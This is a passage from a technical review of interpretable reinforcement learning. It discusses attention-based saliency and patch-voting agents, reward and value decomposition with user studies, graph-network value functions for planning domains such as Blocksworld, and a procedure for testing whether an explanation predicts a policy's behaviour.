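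In the third check, Mott and colleagues blurred one small spot of the Ms. Pac-Man screen at a time and measured how much the action probabilities and the value estimate changed. The action probabilities were most sensitive to the area right around Pac-Man, which matched one query's map. The value estimate was sensitive to paths further ahead, which matched another query's map. A bright area on a map may therefore matter for the agent's estimate of future reward and have little to do with its next move. The same is probably true of the on-screen score, which the agents often attended to and which the researchers say is important for calculating the value.

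### Masks that keep the layout

A less drastic design weights the locations but doesn't add them up. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) adds a small module to a standard Atari network. The module multiplies the features at each location by a positive number and passes the whole grid on. The "free lunch" is a saliency map without a loss in performance, and in six games the agent scored about as well as the standard network or better. In Breakout, for example, it averaged 624 points against the standard network's 618.

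However, the maps were coarse, because each location covered a large area of the screen. Nikulin and colleagues also built a version with smaller areas, called Dense. Its maps were sharp enough to show the agent attending to the oxygen bar in Seaquest just before its submarine surfaced. But Dense scored lower than the standard network, averaging 866 compared with 6,949 in BeamRider and 1,549 compared with 3,867 in Space Invaders.

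Some of this loss comes from summing over locations, which the Dense version had to do to fit into the computer's memory. The sum discards the layout, and the Dense version had no position codes to make up for that. When Nikulin and colleagues added the same sum to the coarse version, its score in BeamRider fell from 6,634 to 3,356. It is therefore unclear how much of the loss the sharper maps themselves caused.

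They also compared the maps with recordings of where human players looked. Most of the maps matched human gaze better than chance, but no design was consistently best. A match with human gaze makes a map more plausible, but an agent's attention doesn't have to follow a person's.

The free-lunch module is hardly a bottleneck, because nothing forces it to be selective. If all its weights were zero, it would multiply every location by the same constant, ln 2, and the agent could still play with an uninformative map.

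*Pay Attention to What and Where?* (Pham and Cangelosi, 2025) addresses a different fault. In most convolutional networks, neighbouring locations process overlapping pieces of the image, so a single object shows up in several locations and the bright spot in the attention map can appear next to the object instead of on it. Pham and Cangelosi point to Mott and colleagues' maps for Space Invaders, where one query's attention lies above and to the left of the enemies and another's lies below and to the left.

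Pham and Cangelosi's interpretable feature extractor first cuts the image into pieces that don't overlap and computes one softmax mask over them. It applies ordinary overlapping convolutions only after the mask, so a bright spot in the mask corresponds to one definite piece of the image. These convolutions also improve performance. Without them, the network scored worse on both of the averages reported for 57 games. With them, the agent's averages were 944% and 157% of human level, compared with 922% and 140% for a network with no attention.

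The evidence that the maps are easier to understand is weaker, since Pham and Cangelosi judged this by looking at them. One of their examples of an unreadable map by Mott and colleagues' agent is from Chopper Command, which the agent had barely learned to play. Their examples from Boxing and Crazy Climber are more convincing, because the agent scored over 600% in both.

### Voting for patches

*Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) takes hard selection furthest, with agents built for two games. In CarRacing, the agent steers a car around a track seen from above. In DoomTakeCover, it moves left and right to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room.

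The agent shrinks the screen to 96 × 96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping patches of 7 × 7 pixels. For each patch, self-attention computes a set of weights over all the patches, which sum to one. The agent adds up the weights that each patch receives and keeps the ten patches with the highest totals. A small recurrent network, the controller, then chooses the action. The only information it receives about the image is the positions of these ten patches.

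If the ten cells of the row voted with the weights from the earlier example, the enemy's cell would collect 6.6 votes, the key's cell 2.4 and each of the others 0.12. An agent that keeps two cells would pass their positions, 3 and 6, to the controller. These numbers would not directly show that the enemy is at 3 and the key at 6. The controller could learn to treat the first number as the enemy's position, but that would work only if the enemy's cell always got the most votes.

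Picking the top ten is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient, so Tang and colleagues trained the agent with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the network's parameters. In every round it draws 256 candidate agents, runs each for several episodes, and shifts the distribution towards the best ones. The method is practical only for small networks, and theirs has 3,667 parameters, compared with about 446,000 for an ordinary policy network trained on CarRacing.

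The agent averaged 914 points in CarRacing, where 900 counts as solving the game, and 1,125 in DoomTakeCover, where the threshold is 750. In CarRacing, the chosen patches mostly lie along the edge of the road and move to the next bend before the car turns. In DoomTakeCover, they lie on fireballs and monsters, but also on the status panel at the bottom of the screen. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller uses the panel as a fixed point for estimating distances.

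They then changed the appearance of the games without retraining. The table compares their CarRacing agent with the ordinary policy network and a world model, an agent that first learns to compress and reconstruct the screen.

| Version of CarRacing | Patch voting | Ordinary network | World model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 914 | 865 | 901 |
| Slightly different colours | 866 | 505 | 655 |
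| Black bars at the sides | 900 | 615 | 166 |
| Red blob in the background | 898 | 855 | 446 |

The pattern in DoomTakeCover was similar. With a new floor texture, the patch-voting agent scored 1,120 and the world model 218.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that these changes suit their method because they leave the important objects alone. The method failed under other changes. When they added a fake second lane next to the road, the car crossed over and drove on it. When they replaced the grass with an online video, the car stopped while the patches settled on a cat. With random noise as the background, all the patches landed on the noise and the score dropped to −58. Even agents trained from scratch with the noise attended only to noise, although their average score rose from 452 with five patches to 660 with twenty.

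In these failures, an engineer can tell immediately from the selected patches that the agent is following the wrong lane, but not why it prefers that lane.

### Regions, sparse masks and crops

A square patch rarely coincides with an object. *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (Pinto and Tavares, 2025) replaces the patches with proto-objects, connected regions of similar colour. The agent reduces the image to at most eight colours and describes each region with 11 numbers, including its colour, size and position. A CarRacing frame contains about 13 such regions, so the vote has far fewer candidates. The controller receives the centre of a single region.

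This agent has 1,406 parameters and scored 910 in CarRacing, compared with 889 for the patch-voting agent when Pinto and Tavares retrained it under the same, smaller training budget. It usually selects the smaller area of grass, which tends to be on the side the car has to turn towards. This strategy is easy to describe, though few people would have guessed it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) uses an object detector to select what the policy sees, masking out everything except the moving objects. The masked image therefore shows what the detector found, regardless of what the policy needs for its next action. Masking prevents the policy from depending on the background, but it can't show which of the remaining objects mattered.

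Gradient descent can also learn hard selection. Horsch and colleagues train a sparse policy network that uses an exact 0 or 1 for each edge between image regions. Training uses a smooth approximation to calculate how to adjust the probabilities. The number of selected regions can vary between states, whereas patch voting always selects ten.

Horsch and colleagues also point out that a learned mask can itself fail in new situations. A common design computes the mask for all the pixels from the whole image, so an unfamiliar background can distort the mask before the policy uses it. The first layer of their network instead decides on each edge using only the two regions it connects. In new levels of Dodgeball, a whole-image mask scored 4.86, less than half their policy's score. In Maze, it did worse than no mask.

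The sparse policy also learned the Maze training levels better, scoring 9.77 against 5.78 for ordinary attention, so not all of its gain comes from coping better with new levels.

The most recent work applies bottlenecks to robot arms, where unselective attention is a practical problem. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) reports that three large robot models often attended to the background or to irrelevant objects after ordinary fine-tuning. *Attention from Action, for Action* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Seeker, a module that learns where a robot should look and crops the camera image accordingly.

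Seeker starts with a query based on the task and the position of the robot's arm and gripper. It uses the query to attend to a 14 × 14 grid of image features, updates the query with the result, and does this three times in total. Seeker then finds the smallest set of grid cells that holds 80% of the final attention and crops the image to a box around them. It learns where to attend by predicting the actions in human demonstrations, without anyone labeling the important objects. Seeker is then frozen, and a separate policy learns to control the robot from the cropped image and an uncropped image from a camera on the robot's wrist.

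With 100 demonstrations for each of six simulated tasks, policies using Seeker succeeded in 62.6% of attempts. The best comparable method, which aims its crops using the moments when the gripper opens, closes or slows down, had a success rate of 42.6%. Policies with crops based on privileged information about the right objects at each stage succeeded in 64.2% of attempts. On a real robot with changed lighting or backgrounds, the success rate was 60% with Seeker and 20% with the next best method.

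Removing the rest of the image was essential. When Zhuang and colleagues gave the policy the full image plus the coordinates of Seeker's box, the success rate was 39.4%. Giving the policy a low-resolution crop hardly changed the success rate, which was 61.2%. As in the sparse policies, a restriction that makes the policy easier to interpret also improved its performance.

Training does less to push Seeker toward the right area when the robot's next action can be predicted without visual input, for instance because the target is always in the same place. The box may then be a poor indication of what matters for the task, and the policy may fail when someone moves the target.

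### Why a bright location is not a reason

As with attention weights in general, a high weight on an enemy doesn't establish that the agent acted because of the enemy. How inferring a cause from attention can go wrong depends on the network's design.

| Design | What gets through | How information from dark areas can also get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mott and colleagues | Four weighted sums | Overlapping convolutions, a recurrent layer before the attention, memory after it |
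| Free-lunch saliency | The whole grid, reweighted | No weight is exactly zero, and later layers can amplify small values |
| Interpretable feature extractor | The whole grid, reweighted | The same, but each weight belongs to one piece of the image |
| Patch voting and proto-objects | Positions of one or ten items | Every item votes on which ones to select, and the controller has a memory |
| Sparse masked attention | Regions with an unbroken path to the output | Convolutional features can include neighbouring areas |
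| Seeker | A crop, its position and the wrist camera | The whole image determines where the crop is |

The features at a location can contain information from elsewhere. In Mott and colleagues' network, the locations are 8 pixels apart, but the first two convolutional layers combine a 20 × 20 pixel area for each one. The recurrent layer then mixes every location with its neighbours at each time step, so after ten steps a location can hold information from about ten locations away. The vector at the enemy's location might therefore record a diver on the other side of the screen. A broad, faint attention map doesn't mean that little information got through, because the network can store information from different places in different positions of the value vectors, so that it survives when the vectors are summed.

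Cropping the raw image prevents this, since pixels outside the crop never enter the policy's own features for that camera. But the choice of crop can still carry information. Suppose Seeker's box always moved to the left half of a table when a red light came on at the edge of the room. The policy could learn to respond to the light by using the box's position, even though the light never appeared inside the box.

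An agent with memory can also act for reasons that its current attention map doesn't show. In the ten-cell row, the agent could read the key's position once, at the start, and then attend only to the enemy while it walks towards the key. The map would then have a single bright cell, on the enemy, even though the agent is going right because it remembers where the key is.

Even an accurate map doesn't show how the policy uses what it selects. An agent that chases an enemy and one that flees from it could have the same map. The map can also be misleading, as with the proto-object agent in DoomTakeCover. The version that selects one region can't see the fireballs, because they disappear when the agent reduces the number of colours. It attends to the rightmost monster and moves left and right in a steady rhythm. This works because the monsters aim at the agent's current position, so a moving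 agent is hard to hit.

This agent averaged 931 points and the retrained patch-voting agent averaged 959, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The patch-voting agent's patches land on fireballs, so it appears to dodge them. Pinto and Tavares suggest that it may be moving rhythmically too and making little use of the fireballs' positions. They didn't test this, for example by removing the fireballs from the image. However, a version of their own agent that selects ten regions scored 1,193 and seemed to react to fireballs more, so the positions are probably useful to an agent that learns to use them.

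With hard selection, the dark areas of an attention map are better evidence of what an agent ignores than the bright areas are of what it uses. An agent can't react to fireballs that never appear in its input, but it may ignore fireballs that do.

An attention map can also appear to confirm a specific theory about what the policy computes. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines whether a policy that had to reach a goal used its attention over 256 landmarks to work out the shortest path. Two trained policies attended to the area around the goal, which happened to contain some of the landmarks on the shortest path. The landmark on the shortest path therefore received 1.59 and 1.43 times as much attention as it would by chance, which could be mistaken for evidence of path planning. The landmark nearest the goal received more, at 2.52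 and 1.85 times chance, and the policy can find that landmark without knowing where the agent is.

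## Splitting a value network into terms that can be read

An attention map can show that an agent attended to an enemy, but not what the agent expected to gain or lose there. A value network estimates gains and losses but outputs only their total. If a designer builds the total from named terms, a person can see which terms favour an action and which count against it. The terms can be types of reward, such as progress and damage, or facts about the state, such as the number of blocks on top of the one the agent needs.

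### One value for each type of reward

Many reward functions are sums of meaningful parts, but the agent is trained only on the total. Reward decomposition keeps the parts separate. The value network has one output head per reward type, and each head estimates the future reward of that type. The agent then picks the action for which these estimates have the highest sum. NEXUS also uses several rewards, but each one trains a separate skill, whereas in reward decomposition all the heads evaluate the same policy.

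Suppose the designer of the ten-cell row gives separate rewards for progress and damage, and the heads produce these estimates in the starting position:

| | Progress | Damage | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jump | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Go right | 5 | −6 | −1 |
| Jump minus go right | −1 | +5 | +4 |

The agent jumps. Going right is slightly better for progress, so avoiding damage decides the matter. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), call the bottom row a reward difference explanation. For each reward type c, it is

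Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

where a₁ is the action the agent prefers and a₂ is the alternative. With two types a person can read the whole list, but a game such as Dota 2 has more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which picks out the differences that matter most.

Suppose five types have differences of +5, +3, +1, −6 and −1. The disadvantages of a₁ add up to 7. The first half of the explanation is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them, which is +5 and +3. The second half shows why both are needed. Without the smaller one, only 5 would remain, and the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds 5 is the −6. The explanation therefore needs only three of the five numbers, +5, +3 and −6.

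### Why the heads need a shared next action

Each head learns from the reward it just received plus its own estimate for the next state. That estimate depends on which action comes next. A 2017 method called Hybrid Reward Architecture, designed to speed up learning, lets each head assume the next action that is best for its own reward type:

target_c = r_c + γ · max_a′ Q_c(s′, a′)

This can produce a bad joint policy, because the heads' values may depend on different future actions. Suppose an agent stands between a coin on its left and a gem on its right. Each is worth 1, and taking either one ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the coin head gives waiting a value of 0.9, since the agent could take the coin on the next move, and the gem head gives it 0.9 for the same reason. Waiting therefore scores 1.8 in total, while taking either object scores only 1, so the agent waits for ever and earns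 nothing.

Juozapaitis and colleagues fix this with an update from earlier work on teams of agents. The heads first add up their estimates to find the best next action for the total, and all of them then use that action:

a* = the action a′ with the highest Σ_c Q_c(s′, a′)

target_c = r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a*)

If a* is the action of taking the coin, the coin head still gives waiting 0.9, but the gem head gives it 0. Waiting now scores 0.9, less than the 1 for taking the coin at once.

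A third option is to use the next action that the agent actually took in training, including the random moves it makes to explore.

| Next action in the update | What each head estimates | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best for that head | What its reward type could earn if it alone chose the actions | The sum is usually too high and the policy can be arbitrarily bad |
| Taken during training | The return of an agent that sometimes moves at random | The estimates don't describe the finished agent, which no longer explores |
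| Best for the sum | The return of the joint policy | The proof covers only tables of values |

The proof in the last row shows that with the shared action, the policy becomes optimal and every head converges to the correct value for that policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Juozapaitis and colleagues checked this in a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and two treasures. The heads with a shared next action learned almost exactly the correct values. This is only weak evidence about deep networks, because each head was a linear function of the agent's cell, which is close to a lookup table.

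In the same grid, the agent whose heads each maximised their own reward stood directly below a treasure and pushed against the wall until the episode ended. Its "gold" head predicted that the agent would collect some gold later, and its "treasure" head predicted that it would collect the treasure later, so the agent rated every action that kept the episode going above taking the treasure. The separate heads made this mistake easy to find.

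The separate terms also revealed faults in agents trained on Lunar Lander, a game in which a rocket has to land gently. Near the landing pad, one agent's choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards (extra rewards that guide training) for low speed and closeness to the pad, although one would expect the crash penalty to matter most. In another version, some heads predicted positive values for rewards that could only be negative, an error that a single total would probably have hidden. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced it to the optimiser, which produced small positive estimates early in training that later updates amplified.

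### What people learn from the bars

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward decomposition on 124 people with no training in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. The agent had six reward types, such as damage to an enemy fort and damage to a friendly one. At each point, participants predicted the agent's choice and then saw what it did. One group got no explanation, one saw bars showing the agent's estimate for each reward type, one saw saliency maps of the inputs that affected those estimates, and one saw both.

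At the end, all participants described how the agent made decisions. People who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). People who saw the bars, with or without the maps, also did better than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The evidence for a similar benefit from the maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

The bars didn't reliably help people predict the next move. At one decision point, everyone who saw only the bars guessed wrong, apparently because the bars didn't show that the agent's own health mattered. At three others, the people with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. The people with no explanation could use a simple rule, such as "it attacks the weakest enemy", while the others tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared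 with 10 for the other three groups combined.

Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent predicted heavy damage to its friends even when it was about to attack an enemy. Yet the trained agent never seemed to attack a friend unless it had no alternative. Anderson and colleagues had used the update that includes exploratory moves, so the heads' predictions still included damage from random attacks that no longer happened. The bars correctly showed the numbers behind the agent's choice, but those numbers were poor predictions of what would happen.

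A bar chart explains one decision, but a person may want to know an agent's general priorities. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) combined the bars with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks out states where the choice of action greatly affects the expected return. They trained agents with different priorities in a driving simulation and in Ms. Pac-Man, then asked 127 people in the driving study and 159 in the Ms. Pac-Man study to identify each agent's highest priority. Participants saw either the HIGHLIGHTS states or randomly chosen ones, with or without bars.

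The bars significantly improved the answers in both games. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and adding it to the bars brought no significant overall gain. The combination may help when two priorities are close. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people with both explanations were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for the bars alone, 26% for HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% for neither. But the confidence intervals for the 55% and 44% figures overlap.

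Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favored the bars, since it asked which rewards mattered and the bars display that. People with bars also saw still images, while the others watched short videos. Those with bars gave better answers but were no more confident in them than people who watched videos of the HIGHLIGHTS states.

Septon and colleagues trained each head to maximise its own reward, a method that Juozapaitis and colleagues had criticised three years earlier. In a check on the driving task, this didn't lower the agent's score. The bars still show the values the agent added up to choose an action, but participants could be misled if they took them as forecasts of the reward the agent would collect.

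### Large terms that don't affect the choice

The tallest bar is not always the reason for an action. If the ten-cell row had a third head that added 10 to every action for eventually reaching the door, that head would have the tallest bar for both jumping and going right. Its difference between the two actions would be zero, so it would not affect the choice.

Subtraction works when there are a few distinct actions to compare, but a robot that sets the force of each motor has infinitely many. For such cases, *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) introduced a measure called influence. It compares the slope of the full value, as the action changes, with the slope it would have if one term were missing. Because the value is a sum, the difference is the slope of the missing term. A term that barely changes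 with the action has little influence, however large it is. Two terms with steep, opposite slopes both have high influence, even if they cancel out.

MacGlashan and colleagues split the critic of soft actor-critic, a standard method for continuous actions. Soft actor-critic trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating value. The first split version chose the lower estimate separately for each reward type, and it did clearly worse than the original. Choosing the critic with the lower total and taking every term from it worked better. With this correction and a method for handling conflicts between the heads during training, the split version performed slightly better than the original on average over eight tasks, though its scores varied more.

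MacGlashan and colleagues used influence mainly to find faults in training. In a task where a two-legged robot has to cross obstacles, the penalty for falling dominated early decisions, and the robot tended to stand still. They cut the weight of that penalty to 0.01 and raised it gradually to 1, and the robot learned to walk forward sooner. In Lunar Lander, the "landing" head's estimates were wrong just after touchdown. The landing reward comes after a delay during which the observations don't change, so the network had no way to predict how soon it would come. Adding an input for the time since the rocket stopped largely corrected the estimates.

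All these terms belong to the critic, so they don't directly explain what the actor does. MacGlashan and colleagues also warn against using the terms to predict what would happen under different priorities. Doubling the weight on damage gives a new total for the current policy, but an agent retrained with that weight would behave differently and collect different rewards.

### Splitting a value by time

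A value can also be a sum over future time steps. In an example by Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, a drone can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, going up has a value of 3.26 and going down 3.52. The totals are similar, but their parts are not:

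- Up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- Down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

The drone goes down because the coins come sooner and are discounted less. Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents to output such lists, with little loss in performance.

The individual terms were wrong when training corrected only their sum. Many different sets of terms add up to the same total, such as 3.52, so each term needs its own target. Likewise, a designer who labels five outputs by reward type but trains only their total can't expect each output to match its label.

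*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) combines the two splits, so a person can see which type of reward the agent expects and when.

### Who chooses the reward types

Splitting the value doesn't show how the network computed each term. The "damage" head might assign −6 to going right because it detected the enemy, or because the agent was in cell 2 and the enemy had always been in cell 3 during training. To address this, Anderson and colleagues made a separate set of saliency maps for each bar, but these maps are post-hoc explanations of an opaque head.

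The choice of types can also change the explanation without changing the agent. In the ten-cell row, the difference of −1 for progress could be split into −3 for time and +2 for position. The total is still +4 and the agent still jumps, but position is now a second reason to jump and time is the reason against it. Both explanations are correct. Which one is more useful depends on what the reader wants to know, and the training process doesn't determine that.

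Usually the designer takes the types from the code of the reward function. *TalkToAgent* (2025) has a language model rewrite that code as a list of named components. This saves work, but somebody still has to check that each name fits what its component rewards. The method also doesn't suit some goals, because the reward has to be a sum of components. If an agent earns a point only when it is both fast and safe, there are no separate amounts for speed and safety.

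### From reward types to features of the state

The value can also be written as a sum over features of the state, without splitting the reward. *VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) does this for a game where a taxi fetches a passenger and drives to a destination. Its value is a weighted sum of 19 yes-or-no features, which include the taxi's row, its column and whether the passenger is on board. Averaged over ten runs, the passenger being on board had the highest weight, which makes sense as a subgoal.

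A plain weighted sum is easy to read, but it gives each row and column a fixed score, so it can't represent how the best place for the taxi depends on where the passenger is. Kim and colleagues also tried a version with a weight for every pair of features, which helps with this but has 19 × 19 = 361 weights. In both versions, the sum only supplies extra rewards during training. An ordinary Q-network picks the actions, so the weights don't directly explain any of them.

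Features built with logic can express more while remaining readable. Researchers have studied them mostly in classical planning, where the agent knows the facts about the current state and the effect of every action. A state's value is usually the number of steps left to the goal, so the agent works out where each action would lead and moves to the state with the lowest value.

### Two variables and counting

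In *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2021) asked which logical features a message-passing network can compute. They used a known link between such networks and C₂, first-order logic with two variables and counting.

A formula in this logic can use only two variable names, say x and y, but it can reuse a name once it no longer needs the object that had it. Counting adds phrases such as "there are at least three x". Reusing names goes a long way. To say that there is a stack of blocks on x, one can write:

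P₀(x): x is clear, meaning that nothing is on it

P_k(x): there is a y on x for which P_{k−1}(y) holds

P₃(x) then says that exactly three blocks lie above x. It involves four blocks, but each line mentions only two.

Message passing also works one link at a time. An object's vector records what kinds of neighbours it has and roughly how many, but not which neighbour was which. An ordinary graph network can't distinguish two separate triangles from a ring of six nodes if all the nodes start out the same, because every node has two neighbours in both cases. A formula has to refer to three nodes at once to describe a triangle.

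Ordinary message passing can compute the yes-or-no node properties expressible in a logic slightly smaller than C₂, in which each new variable must be linked to the previous one by an edge. If every node also receives a summary of the whole graph in each round, the network can compute all those expressible in C₂.

### A value formula for Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a puzzle in which a robot hand moves one block at a time. Suppose the goal is to clear a particular block, the target. Ståhlberg and colleagues write the exact number of steps left as

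V* = [α and H] + Σ_k (2k − 1) · [B_k]

A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. α means that the target isn't clear yet, H that the hand is holding a block, and B_k that exactly k blocks are on top of the target. All of these are C₂ features.

With three blocks above the target and an empty hand, only B₃ is true, so the value is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. The steps are pick, put, pick, put, pick.

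| After | Blocks above target | Hand | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 3 | Empty | 5 |
| Pick | 2 | Holding | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Put | 2 | Empty | 3 |
| Pick | 1 | Holding | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Put | 1 | Empty | 1 |
| Pick | 0 | Holding | 0 |

The last block can stay in the hand because lifting it clears the target, which makes α false. The formula also shows why the robot shouldn't start by taking a block from another tower. The hand would then be full with three blocks still on the target, so the value would rise to 1 + 5 = 6.

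### What the networks learned

Ståhlberg and colleagues trained graph networks to predict the number of steps left in small problems, without building this formula into the networks. They used solutions from a conventional planner for training and tested the networks on larger problems. The eleven tasks, most with a single goal, came from simplified versions of nine planning domains. They included stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms, delivering packages, running a lift, parking cars and operating satellites.

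The best version, which combined messages with a smooth maximum, solved all 306 test problems, 300 of them in the fewest possible steps. With a sum instead, only 242 solutions were optimal, and the theory doesn't explain the difference.

The other six problems all came from Rovers, in which vehicles collect samples and each vehicle has its own map. Finding the nearest vehicle that can reach a sample takes three variables, because a feature has to relate a vehicle, a place and the next place. Ståhlberg and colleagues tested this explanation on a simpler task with robot vacuum cleaners. When all the robots shared a map, the network solved 20 of 20 problems optimally. With separate maps it solved one, and limiting the number of robots to five raised that only to four, so the main problem was the separate maps rather than having several robots.

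They also checked whether the networks had learned the features in their formulas. They fitted a linear function to predict those features from numbers in the networks' last layers.

| Task | Known features | Total error on test problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear a block | 2 | 0.16 |
| Put one block on another | 6 | 0.96 |
| The same, with two features added together | 5 | 0.23 |
| Move a ball | 5 | 0.11 |
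| Deliver a package | 4 | 1.13 |
| The same, with two features added together | 3 | 0.48 |
| Visit a place | 1 | 1.91 |

The match is good in two tasks and partial in the rest. To put block x on block y, the robot has to clear both. The formula has separate features for the blocks above x and the blocks above y, but the network mostly learned their sum. The sum is enough because the formula multiplies both features by the same number. In the last task, the network's estimates ranked distances correctly but weren't proportional to them, and every solution was still optimal.

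The readable sum comes from the researchers' own analysis of the task, and the network computes something similar. Like the probes in the Sokoban agent, this test works only for features that somebody has already thought of. For a domain with no known formula, we would have only a network that plans well and a theorem about the kind of features it could be using.

Chen (2025), in *Relational GNNs Cannot Learn C2 Features for Planning*, shows that the theorem doesn't apply to this architecture. Suppose there are two objects, a and b, and the goal facts are q(a, b) and q(b, a). In one state, both goal facts already hold, so no steps are left. In another, q(a, a) and q(b, b) hold instead, and the goal is two steps away. A C₂ formula can distinguish the states because it can express that a goal fact is missing. But in both states, each object appears once as the first argument of a true fact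 and once as the second. If a and b start with the same vector, they receive the same messages in both states, and the network gives both states the same value.

Chen tried 100,000 random settings of the network's weights, and the two outputs never differed by more than 1%. When trained directly on the two states, the network did no better than if it had answered 1 for both, halfway between the correct values of 0 and 2. An older encoding, with objects as nodes and each two-place predicate as a labelled edge, does match the logic.

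This network may therefore be unable to learn a feature even if C₂ can express it. The good results on the 306 problems still stand, as such symmetrical cases may be rare there.

### Adding derived facts

When a value needs three variables, one remedy is to compute the missing relation beforehand and add it to the state as a fact. *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2022) tests this on Logistics, in which trucks and planes carry packages between cities. Relating a package to the location of the truck it is in takes three variables: the package, the truck and the location. When this relation and three others like it were added to the state, the share of problems solved rose from 60% to 100%.

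Both figures come from an agent that remembers the states it has visited and never returns to one. Without that rule, the added facts raised the share only from 0% to 14%. With the value function alone, the agent often loops through the same states, so even someone who understood the function perfectly would need the extra rule to predict what the agent does. The solutions were also more than five times the shortest possible length where a comparison was available.

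Derived facts can also help a network measure long distances. A network with 30 rounds of messages can't measure a path longer than 30 steps. In a task about collecting spanners along a corridor, Ståhlberg and colleagues added a fact for every pair of locations where one can be reached from the other. The network can then find the distance to the exit in a single round by counting the locations ahead. With the added facts, a network with 2 rounds solved all of the problems, whereas a network with 10 rounds had solved 33% without them.

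Derived facts are easier to read than relations the network works out for itself, because they come with names. But a person has to know which facts to add, and there can be many of them. A corridor with 100 locations can require facts about up to 10,000 pairs of locations, which makes training much slower.

The 2022 work also dropped the requirement that the value be the exact number of steps left. Instead, every state needed a next state whose value was at least 1 lower, with a loose limit on how far the values could differ from the true distances. Trained this way, the network solved all 20 problems in the full version of Blocksworld, which has many goals at once. When Ståhlberg and colleagues required the value to be exactly 1 more than that of the best next state, as Q-learning-style methods do, the network solved none. Finding the shortest solution in the full version is NP-hard, so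 a simple formula for the exact number of steps probably doesn't exist. A value that only has to fall on the way to the goal is easier to learn, but readers can't interpret it as a count of steps.

### Beyond two variables

A network can also gain expressive power by storing vectors for groups of objects. Storing one for every group of three gives it the power of three-variable logic, but 100 objects form a million ordered triples, and the time to exchange messages grows with the fourth power of the number of objects. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2024), in *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains*, approximate this with vectors for pairs, which number only 10,000 for 100 objects. If a package is in a truck and the truck is at an airport, the pairs (package, truck) and (truck, airport) both send messages to the pair (package, airport). The network can therefore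 derive the relation that a person previously had to add. A setting controls how many of these combinations of pairs the network considers, and the network clearly outperformed the original even at the smallest setting that includes any.

Three-variable power seems to be enough for most standard planning problems, according to *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026). More expressive networks need more data and are harder to train, and the extra power doesn't always improve results. They are also harder to interpret. In a problem with 100 objects, someone interpreting the learned features would have to examine 10,000 vectors instead of 100. The relation between the package and the airport would be somewhere among those vectors, but without the name it had when a person added it.

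## Testing whether an explanation matches what the policy does

Ståhlberg and colleagues could compare what their value networks had learned with formulas they already knew to be correct. Most policies have no such formula, but researchers can still test an explanation by using it to predict how the policy will respond to a change, then making the change and checking the prediction.

### A test in five steps

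Suppose the explanation for a move in the ten-cell row is "the agent jumped because there was an enemy in the next cell". A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the prediction in advance. If the explanation is true, the agent should go right instead of jumping once the enemy is gone.
2. Change what the explanation names. Remove the enemy, leave everything else alone and record the new action.
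3. Change something the explanation leaves out. Without the door, the agent should still jump.
4. Make a random change of about the same size, such as erasing a patch of empty floor from the image. This measures how often any change at all alters the action.
5. Repeat the test on unfamiliar states, such as ones with two enemies or with the enemy behind the agent.

Suppose a larger version of the game is tested on 200 states in which the agent jumps. In this invented example, removing the enemy changes the action in 170 states (85%), and removing the door changes it in 12 (6%). If the states are independent samples, the 95% confidence intervals are about 79% to 89% and about 3% to 10%. Successive frames of one episode are not independent, so using them would leave more uncertainty than these intervals suggest.

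These rates support only the conclusion that, in states like these, the policy's choice usually depends on whether the enemy is there and rarely on the door. Even this conclusion depends on the result of the random change. If erasing empty floor altered the action in 150 states, the 170 changes after removing the enemy would mostly reflect a fragile policy, whereas a count of 10 would clearly show that the enemy matters.

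The 170 changes of action don't establish that the agent jumps because the enemy is in the next cell. An agent that jumped whenever an enemy was anywhere on the screen would get the same result, and the tester would have to move the enemy further away to tell the two apart. The total also includes every change of action, although the prediction was that the agent would go right. If the agent went left in 100 of the 170 states, the prediction failed in those 100.

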